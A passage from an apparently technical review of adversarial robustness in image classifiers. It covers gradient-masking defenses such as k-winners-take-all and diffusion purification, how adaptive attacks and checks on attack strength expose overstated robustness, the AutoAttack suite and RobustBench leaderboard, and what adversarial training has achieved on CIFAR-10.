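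Suppose a layer keeps its k = 2 largest values and sets the rest to zero. If its values are 0.90, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.10, the output is 0.90, 0.52, 0 and 0. If a small change to the image raises the third value to 0.53, the output becomes 0.90, 0, 0.53 and 0. Suppose the next layer gives the second value a weight of +1 and the third a weight of −1. The change of 0.03 then moves their combined contribution from +0.52 to −0.53, a jump of 1.05. Before the jump, the slope with respect to the third value was exactly zero because that value was not among the two largest, so an attacker could not have predicted from the gradient that a large jump was so close.

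A real network has thousands of such values in each layer, so these borders lie close together around every image. Between borders, a program can compute the gradient correctly, but the gradient is useless a short distance away. Each PGD step crosses many borders at once, so the gradient doesn't show what the output will be where the step ends. The jumps that make the attack harder also create adversarial examples, because a tiny change to the image can greatly change the network's output.

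The attackers in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* began with the hypothesis that they needed a smooth approximation of the network. The loss at a single point jumps about, but the average loss over a small neighbourhood changes gradually, much as a staircase looks like a ramp from far enough away. A common way to estimate the slope of that average is

ĝ = (1/N) · Σᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x)] · uᵢ / σ

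where the uᵢ are random directions and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Directions that raise the loss count in favour of moving that way, and directions that lower it count against. The idea is close to EOT, although k-WTA itself involves no randomness: the attacker supplies the random draws.

The attack that cut accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16% used 20,000 small changes to the image to estimate each gradient and ran PGD for 100 steps, which took about two million evaluations of the network per image. The network had also had adversarial training, which would have left it far more robust with an ordinary activation function than it was with k-WTA.

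RobustBench gives three robust accuracy figures for k-WTA, two for one network and one for another. AutoAttack left the first network, a DenseNet-121, with 18.50% robust accuracy, and a stronger attack, with 30 restarts of a gradient-free random search, left it with 7.40%. The third figure, 0.16%, is for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks was therefore enough to show that the DenseNet was weak, but its figure was more than twice the stronger attack's. Nobody has reported running the 20,000-sample attack on the DenseNet, so 7.40% may also be too high.

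### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is a harder case, because some of its robustness has survived every re-evaluation within the usual budget. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images one small step at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used one as a filter in a defense called DiffPure. DiffPure first mixes the incoming image x with random noise z:

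x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

The number a, between 0 and 1, is small enough that the noise drowns out the attacker's changes but large enough that the object stays recognisable. The diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 steps, adding a little randomness at each step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

The paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same size and without extra data in its comparison reached 65.24%. The 70.64% figure is the lower of the results from the standard and randomized versions of AutoAttack, both run on 512 images.

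Those attacks depended on an approximate gradient. Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step, and 100 steps need more memory than a graphics processor has. The paper instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This method needs little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver.

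In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method of computing gradients. They built a shorter version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, computed the gradient through it, and used that gradient to attack the full defense. With 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used adjoint gradients. The gradient for DiffPure was still approximate because it came from the shorter purifier, although other researchers often describe these as full-gradient results.

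Later teams obtained exact gradients by checkpointing, which stores only the images passed between denoising steps and recomputes everything inside a step when the gradient calculation reaches it. This roughly doubles the running time, but graphics processor memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Attack | Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
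|---|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, 2022 | BPDA with EOT | Identity stand-in | 81.40% |
| *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, 2022 | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack | Shorter purifier | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with EOT | Shorter purifier | 46.84% |

With exact gradients, *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) measured 41.76% with PGD and 42.75% with an attack that adjusts its own step size. It used 510 images, which gives an uncertainty of about four points either way from sample size alone, so the estimates between 42% and 47% are hard to tell apart. All of them are far below 70.64% and well below the result for the adversarially trained network that DiffPure had seemed to beat.

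Du and colleagues also ran BPDA against the same DiffPure defense, using the same images and budget as in their exact-gradient attack. They measured 86.08% robust accuracy, so a team that relied on BPDA alone would have overestimated it by about 44 points.

Du and colleagues found an even larger error in a purifier that uses a different kind of generative model, an energy-based model. Its inventors had reported 54.90% accuracy under attack using BPDA, but with exact gradients the accuracy fell to 6.08%. Du and colleagues had to give the purifier a smoother activation function before running this test. The smoothed version still kept 49.80% under BPDA, so nearly all of the fall comes from the change of gradient.

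DiffPure's remaining 42% is a real improvement on an undefended classifier, which the same attacks would reduce to about zero. But much of the improvement seems to come from randomness rather than from cleaning the image. One hint is in the original paper, where robust accuracy was 39.86% instead of 70.64% when the denoising steps added no fresh noise. Liu and colleagues tested the idea by giving the attacker the exact random numbers the defense would use, and purifiers of this type lost most of their robustness. A developer can reasonably object that a real attacker would not have those numbers, just as an attacker doesn't have a secret key. This objection holds only if the system draws fresh, unpredictable numbers for every image.

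The randomness also limits the attacks. Liu and colleagues found that DiffPure's robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 69.04% with one draw per step and 55.96% with ten. More draws give a better estimate of the average gradient, but the average may not be the most damaging direction for any particular draw. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to EOT and concentrate their attack on the draws where the purifier is most vulnerable.

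*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to score a defense that uses randomness. Du and colleagues purify each finished adversarial example 50 times and check whether the combined prediction is right. When they made attack images with the method from *DiffAttack* (2023) and scored them this way, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, although the original paper reported 46.88%. They warn that an attack looks stronger than it is if the tester counts an image as broken as soon as one random draw gives a wrong answer.

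Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) take nearly the opposite view in *DiffBreak*. They object to testing only one random purification of each image because an attacker may be able to submit the same image again. Suppose the purifier fails on a given adversarial example 10% of the time. The combined prediction over 50 draws will almost certainly be correct, so Du and colleagues would count the image as robust. But an attacker with ten attempts has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things, and the threat model has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

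*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure under an attack from *DiffBreak*. The attack makes smooth, large-scale changes that keep the image visually similar to the original, but it does not limit each pixel's change to 8/255. The result shows that purification fails against this kind of change, but the 0.0% is not directly comparable with the 42%.

New purifiers are still tested unevenly. *NADD* (2026) uses a purifier short enough for full gradients and follows Lee and Kim's procedure with 20 draws. *PurSAMERE* (2026) relies on BPDA for its adaptive tests and acknowledges that the gradient is approximate. It sets a strict condition by removing the purifier's randomness and giving the attacker full knowledge, but running BPDA for 200 steps instead of 20 does not correct a gradient that points the wrong way.

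### Checking the attack itself

Simple checks can show that an attack is too weak, even if no one has found a stronger one. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the allowed perturbation until accuracy reaches zero, confirming that many small steps beat one large step, comparing white-box attacks with transfer and gradient-free attacks, and adding steps until the result stops changing.

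The large-budget check works because an attacker with a budget of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1, can turn every image into the same grey square. No classifier can then exceed about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The paper on error-correcting networks, one of the thirteen defenses, reported nearly 40% at that budget, so its attack must have been failing. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* ran the check at 128/255, about half the range, and its two filters still had 30% and 35% accuracy. That budget lets an attacker nearly erase a web page, so the attack was probably missing some adversarial examples, though a test on ten pages is too small to show how many.

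An attack can pass most of these checks and still be weak. The DiffPure paper added random draws until robust accuracy stopped falling, and confirmed that a solver step ten times smaller barely changed the result. The reported robust accuracy was still at least 24 points too high. Adding draws or steps shows whether a particular attack's result has stabilized, but can't rule out that an attack with a better gradient would lower accuracy further.

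In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues proposed six automatic warning signs in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Their program inspects the record of an attack on each image and looks for

- gradients that are zero or missing
- predictions that change unpredictably between nearby inputs
- runs that found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later image that fails
- runs that stopped while the loss was still rising
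- examples that fool the model used to compute gradients but not the real defense
- attacks that fail even with no limit on the change

Each sign suggests a specific fix, such as BPDA for missing gradients or more steps for an unfinished run. The program helps less when a search finishes normally with a mediocre result, because nothing in the search's record looks wrong.

The shape of the loss curve is not a reliable guide to robustness either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained versions had similar loss curves and similarly steady gradients but substantially different robust accuracy. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished them better. This is a small study of one simple design, but it is a reason not to treat a smooth, flattening curve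 as proof of robustness.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, also from 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues test attacks more directly by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they replace the network's last layer with a new two-class layer. They train this layer so that points close to the image fall in one class and at least one point at the edge of the perturbation budget falls in the other. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so an attack that often misses it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

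The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed the test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defenses passed. A tester can therefore learn that an attack is inadequate before anyone has broken the defense, which none of the other checks can guarantee. Passing is weaker evidence that an attack is adequate, because the planted example may be easier to find than the ones in the original network, and because the test replaces the layer that some defenses depend on.

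## What do the standard attack suite and leaderboard establish?

Designing an attack for each new defense takes skill and time, and a defense's inventors often get it wrong even when they follow published advice. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack so that anyone could run a fairly strong test without choosing settings. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defense and do not claim that it is the strongest attack.

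### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps towards any wrong answer.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, a boundary attack, also aims at nine classes in turn. It treats the border between the correct class and the target as flat near the current image and looks for the smallest change that crosses it.
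4. Square Attack is a black-box attack that tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeps the ones that help, and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Auto-PGD is PGD with an automatic step size. In ordinary PGD the tester picks one step size α and keeps it throughout. Croce and Hein found that the loss then levels off after a few steps, so running the attack for longer achieves little. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and considers halving it at fixed checkpoints. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step if either

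- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
- the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.

The attack starts with large steps to explore the permitted range, then uses smaller ones to refine the best result. Each time it halves the step size, it returns to the best image found so far. For a budget of 8/255, the first 22 steps have size 16/255. The attack keeps that size if at least 17 of them raised the loss and the best loss has improved. Otherwise, it halves the size to 8/255.

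Each update also carries some momentum from the previous one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 · (zᵗ⁺¹ − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

where zᵗ⁺¹ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach.

### A loss that ignores scale

The previous section showed that cross-entropy gives no usable gradient when a network's scores are very large. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing the margin between the top scores by another difference of scores:

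DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is positive only if the network's answer is wrong.

Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. A second network's logits are 100 times larger on every image, so it gives the same answers.

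| Quantity | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Margin loss | −2 | −200 |
| Slope of cross-entropy for the runner-up's logit | 0.117 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |

The factor of 100 cancels in the ratio, so the gradient of the DLR loss with respect to the pixels is the same for both networks. With cross-entropy, an attacker gets a good gradient from the first network and none from the second.

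The targeted form, for a chosen wrong class t, needs a slightly different denominator:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

With the original denominator, the loss would be exactly −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target ranked third, so its gradient would be zero. The new formula uses the fourth-highest logit, so it works only for classifiers with at least four classes.

An attack's loss function matters more than its step size. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best. Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, lowered that to 54.00%, and replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. The older margin loss did nearly as well on average, at 49.46%, but on some networks it was up to 21 points worse than DLR, and never more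 than 5 points better.

### Re-testing published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent conference papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Most of the other drops were below six points. The largest drops included one network trained on MNIST, which fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a test that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

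This re-test covered far more defenses than the hand-made attacks described earlier, and it needed no specific knowledge of each one. It left some out because several developers did not reply or could not supply a network or code.

The results for three CIFAR-10 networks show why the suite needs attacks of different kinds. All figures are percentages of images still classified correctly.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
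|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| A network with a redesigned training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a point of each other on the ordinary adversarially trained network. On the network with the redesigned loss, a tester who used only cross-entropy would have reported 89.48% robust accuracy when the network had none. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, where the gradient-free attack did best. Robust accuracy under all the attacks combined can also be lower than under any single attack, because the attacks succeed on different images.

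The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four. Used alone, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the inventors had reported for 45 of the 49 networks, and it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack. The other three fell behind by as much as 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

### The version for randomized defenses

Croce and Hein changed the suite for defenses that use randomness. Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step (the EOT method) and uses untargeted losses. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the network, and it stops after trying 1,000 changes because the extra runs make each one take more computation. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the border between two classes that a slightly different random draw undoes the misclassification.

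In all nine cases tried, this version gave lower accuracy than the inventors had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 points. But the nine cases come from only three papers, and six of the cases involve one family of networks, tested at two budgets. For those six, Croce and Hein attacked the member that randomness affected little, without averaging, and reused the resulting images on the others. The averaging itself was therefore tested on only three networks.

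Averaging gradients over 20 draws reduces random noise but does not correct an error that every draw shares. Inaccurate gradients are one reason AutoAttack overstated the robustness of DiffPure, the purification defense described earlier. The suite also does not specify how many times an attacker may submit the same image.

### RobustBench's entry rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard. The main CIFAR-10 ranking uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and a separate one uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. To enter, researchers must have a public paper and share the trained network. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a network they have not received, but they mark the result as unverified.

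They exclude classifiers of three kinds:

- Classifiers whose gradients are zero for most inputs, for example because they round the pixel values. Gradient attacks get nowhere on these, gradient-free attacks are weaker, and a method such as BPDA needs a stand-in chosen for each defense.
- Classifiers with a random component. Their answer to the same image can change from run to run, so robust accuracy needs a different definition, and random noise weakens the standard attacks.
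- Classifiers that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

The maintainers say they will relax these rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for such defenses. Until then, a defense's absence from the leaderboard doesn't mean it is weak. Diffusion purification, for instance, is missing because it is randomized.

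Some permitted networks still make gradient attacks less effective, so AutoAttack includes a warning. It appears when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the white-box attacks reached, or 20 images in a test set of 10,000. If Square Attack fools the network on images that the white-box attacks missed, the gradients were probably misleading. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning after Square Attack lowered the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy by more than 10 points.

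The warning misses some cases. In April 2026, RobustBench marked AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for k-winners-take-all and for SODEF, the stability-based defense whose score fell by seven points under transferred examples. It did not mark either of the two MeanSparse networks, although BPDA lowered their scores by 2.2 and 3.1 points. This is probably because Square Attack is much weaker than a working gradient attack on well-trained networks, as the 53.10% in the first row of the table shows. If a defense damages the gradients only slightly, the white-box attacks miss the images that are hardest to break, and Square Attack usually fails on those too. For 32 of the 99 entries, the leaderboard lists the warning's status as "unknown".

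The leaderboard ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy measured under any attack, which it lists in a separate column. The order would be considerably different if it ranked them by AutoAttack score, with SODEF fifth instead of sixteenth.

The two columns differ for only 16 of the 99 entries. In 11 of these, the gap is at most 0.13 points and comes from an extra attack that the inventors ran themselves. The figures are identical for the other 83 entries, either because stronger attacks failed or because nobody tried one. The leaderboard does not record unsuccessful attempts, so a reader can't tell which.

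### Over-fitting to a fixed suite

AutoAttack's settings are public and fixed, so a developer can run it on many versions of a network and keep the one with the best score. This selects for real robustness, but also for anything that happens to hamper AutoAttack's four attacks.

Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a network that all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and AutoAttack overstates each by a random amount between 0 and 4 points. The average score is 52%. If the developer publishes the version with the highest score, its expected score is 53.8%, so the selection adds nearly two points of error. This can happen without anyone cheating, and it also happens across a whole field when many teams submit networks and readers look only at the top few.

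Croce and colleagues foresaw this problem and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. They also say they will replace AutoAttack if an equally automatic attack that needs similar computation proves consistently better. Both remedies depend on someone developing these attacks, and attackers have less reason to examine a network that improves on the previous best by half a point than one presented as a breakthrough.

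Attacks can overfit as well. For years, researchers have tested new attacks on the same two adversarially trained networks. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the best and second-best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by 0.03 points. An attack that wins by so little on one familiar network may be no better on others.

### Has a stronger suite replaced AutoAttack?

AttackBench (2025) checks individual attack implementations by comparing each with many others on the same networks. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the network on each image instead of working within a fixed budget. A single run therefore gives a curve of robust accuracy against budget. For example, if the smallest changes found for five images are 2/255, 5/255, 7/255, 9/255 and 12/255, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255.

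AttackBench runs a pool of attacks with the same limit on queries, takes the smallest change that any of them found for each image, and draws the resulting curve, called the attack frontier. An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

score = (A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_frontier)

A_attack and A_frontier are the areas under the two curves, and A₀ is clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. If clean accuracy is 90% and the frontier reaches zero at 20/255, then A₀ is 0.9 × 20 = 18 in units of 1/255. An attack with an area of 7, compared with 6.5 for the frontier, scores (18 − 7)/(18 − 6.5), or about 96%. A score of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better.

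*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) uses this score to build combinations of attacks. AttackBench judges each attack alone and gives them all the same number of queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. This wastes queries on attacks that duplicate one another. *Adversarial Frontiers* starts with seven minimum-norm methods and repeatedly gives the next queries to the method that improves the average score most per query. It builds the combinations on 17 networks and tests them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each.

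| Norm | Held-out networks where the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | The same at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

These figures are for ensembles with 12,000 queries per image. AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 in the ℓ∞ tests, depending on how soon it broke each network. The whole-curve comparison is approximate because AutoAttack works at one perturbation budget at a time, so the team had to interpolate its curve from about ten points.

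On the most common test, ℓ∞ robustness at the standard budget, the new attacks were on average no stronger than AutoAttack. This is good evidence that AutoAttack is close to the limit of what gradient attacks can do against ordinary adversarially trained networks. The evidence is weaker for ℓ2, where one ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Since every attack in the pool uses gradients, they could all fail on a network that masks its gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn against using the pool to test such defenses. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

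### Results at other budgets and norms

A leaderboard score applies to only one perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks at different ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some of this movement is unsurprising because developers had trained the networks for different norms. Under ℓ∞, the team found only one pair of networks that swapped places at a budget above the standard one.

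Changing the norm makes a bigger difference. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first for ℓ∞ kept 66.5% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, but only 9.1% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values.

Robust accuracy at one attack budget can be a poor guide to robust accuracy at another. In Durgule's August 2026 study of PGD attacks on clothing pictures, two adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26% at a budget of 0.1, so a leaderboard at that budget would have put them almost level. At 0.2, they had 8.35% and 68.24%. The networks differed in their training; the weaker one had seen only changes of up to 0.1.

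These numbers also weaken the study's main argument, that networks with very different robustness can have similar loss curves. Durgule compared the accuracies at 0.2 with published curves recorded at 0.1, where the networks were about equally robust and one would expect similar curves. The tests used only PGD, so AutoAttack might lower all four figures.

### Faster screening

Running AutoAttack on a large network is slow, so a quick way to predict its result would be useful. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) offers one as part of a toolkit with over 50 attacks. Before any attack, it measures how well a network separates the classes internally and how large its gradients are. Talluri reports that the separation measure took about 12 seconds of graphics-processor time per network instead of 360, and ranked ten RobustBench networks in a similar order to AutoAttack (a rank correlation of 0.82, where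 1 is perfect agreement).

The reference data are out of date and not fully reliable. Talluri describes a network with 70.69% robust accuracy as the state of the art, but it ranked fifth on RobustBench in the same month. The leader, from a 2024 paper, had 73.71%. Three of the ten reference scores also don't match RobustBench's figures for the networks named. For example, Talluri lists a ResNeSt network at 60.27%, while RobustBench lists it at 62.79%. Either the names or the scores are wrong, and the reported correlation depends on both.

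Talluri also says that the screening detects gradient masking in 92% of cases, but chose the threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 known examples. The gradient check flags networks with large gradients. Defensive distillation made gradients vanish, so this check alone would have missed it, although the full tool also compares white-box with black-box attacks and tests sensitivity to noise. One of the two leaderboard networks that the gradient check flagged comes from a paper on fast adversarial training. On that network, Croce and Hein had found white-box attacks clearly stronger than the black-box Square Attack, whereas masking usually produces the opposite result. The check may simply have picked out the two least robust networks in the set.

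### What a good AutoAttack score supports

A low AutoAttack score shows conclusively that a network is not robust, but a high one is useful mainly for comparing deterministic networks of a similar kind, in the same norm and at the same budget. AutoAttack probably overstates the robustness of two ordinary adversarially trained networks by similar small amounts, so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than either score. This reasoning fails if one of the networks has an unusual component that might interfere with the attacks, as MeanSparse and SODEF do.

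A comparison of training methods should also use networks of similar size with similar training data. Croce and colleagues mark every network trained on extra data because the extra data gives a clear advantage. In RobustBench's April 2026 ranking, two networks from the same paper on adversarial training differ by 3.4 points because one is larger and was trained on 50 million synthetic images instead of 20 million. If a new training method also uses more data, a three-point gain may come entirely from the data.

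Small differences between leaderboard scores can be due to chance. Suppose two networks are attacked on the same 10,000 test images. The first withstands the attack on 300 images where the second fails, and the second withstands it on 250 where the first fails. The first leads by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.23 points, so its lead is only just larger than one would expect from the choice of test images. Many neighbouring networks on the leaderboard differ by less than 0.5 points.

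Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in real use. A developer can use the leaderboard to see which of several ordinary networks best resists small pixel changes, and to decide which ones to test with an attack designed specifically for them.

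## How much robustness has adversarial training produced?

Most of the robustness of the top-ranked networks on RobustBench comes from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, adversarial training has raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to 73.71% for the 2024 network that RobustBench ranked first in April 2026. A network with ordinary training scores 0%. The 2024 network still fails on more than a quarter of the test images, and adversarial training protects much less against kinds of change that were not used in training.

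### Training against an attack

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead lower the average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If the loss stayed close to zero for every permitted change, no attack within the budget could succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

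Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so the training program uses PGD to approximate it. On CIFAR-10, one training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images, randomly cropped and flipped.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD against the current network.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
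5. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then discard the altered images and take the next batch.

Step 5 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the attacker's best choice. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions by showing that the slope of the maximum loss, as the weights change, equals the slope of the loss at the altered images that produce that maximum. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the team's experiments.

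### TRADES and its trade-off term

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a network's errors under attack into two groups. Some images are wrong even without an attack. Others are right but lie so close to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, that a permitted change can push them across it. Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each group:

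loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the original image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. The developer chooses β, which appears in the paper as 1/λ.

A small example with two classes shows how the second term can reduce accuracy. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the worst altered version, so it is right both times. Network B gives the correct class 0.4 on both, so it is wrong both times. A's loss is 0.105 + 0.226β, and B's is 0.916 for any β. With β = 1, A has the lower loss, at 0.33. With β = 6, A's loss rises to 1.46, so minimizing the loss favors B on this image because B's answer is stable.

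Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 5 when training a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. Its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%.

They also show that some data make a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable. In one example, a line is divided into stripes of width ε that belong alternately to two classes. A perfect classifier gets every point right, but an attacker can always move a point into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right only half the time, but no attack can lower its accuracy. Real photographs probably pose less of a problem, since people can recognise most of them after a change of 8/255.

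### Why this defense has survived

An image can be represented as a point, and its perturbation budget as a square around it. Ordinary training only has to separate the points, while adversarial training has to separate whole squares, which usually takes a more complicated boundary and therefore a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to give the same answer for every image.

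Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the images, which leaves fewer adversarial examples to find. Many of the broken defenses left the boundary roughly where it was and interfered with the search for adversarial examples. An adversarially trained network usually has no rounding step, random filter or separate detector for an adaptive attack to get around, and its gradients still point towards the nearest errors. Later attacks have therefore lowered its accuracy under attack only slightly. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack gives 44.04%. The main TRADES network fell further, from a reported 56.61% to 53.08%.

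Adversarial training does not guarantee informative gradients, however, because a network can also lower its loss under the training attack by making that attack fail. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained networks with single-step FGSM at large budgets. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces but had no robustness against PGD.

TRADES can fail in a similar way. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports this on CIFAR-100, among networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds.

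| CIFAR-100 network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who chose between these two networks by their PGD scores would pick the one with half the robust accuracy. The unstable run's low score under Square Attack is the sign of gradient masking described earlier. With β = 3, gradient masking occurred in all ten runs that used 128 images per weight update, seven of ten that used 256, and none that used 512. Li and colleagues found it less often at higher values of β. A developer therefore has to test each trained network, even when the training method has a good record.

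### Where the gain on CIFAR-10 came from

Some pairs of published networks differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what each change contributed. The table below uses results from RobustBench and from the two papers behind its latest records. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69% by training on images from a better generative model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.71%. Most of the networks are WideResNets, which are convolutional networks whose names give their depth and width.

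| What changed | Networks compared | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 images only, 2017 and 2022 | 44.04% → 58.04% | 14.0 |
| Network size | WideResNet-28-10 and 70-16, in five papers that trained both on the same data | – | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| Extra images from outside CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16, both from one 2020 paper | 57.14% → 65.87% | 8.7 |
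| Better image generator | WideResNet-28-10, 1 million synthetic images each | 60.73% → 63.96% | 3.2 |
| 50 times as many synthetic images, five times as much training | WideResNet-70-16, 1 million and 50 million images | 65.54% → 70.69% | 5.2 |
| Smaller network and more data for the same computation | WideResNet-70-16 and 82-8 | 70.69% → 71.59% | 0.9 |
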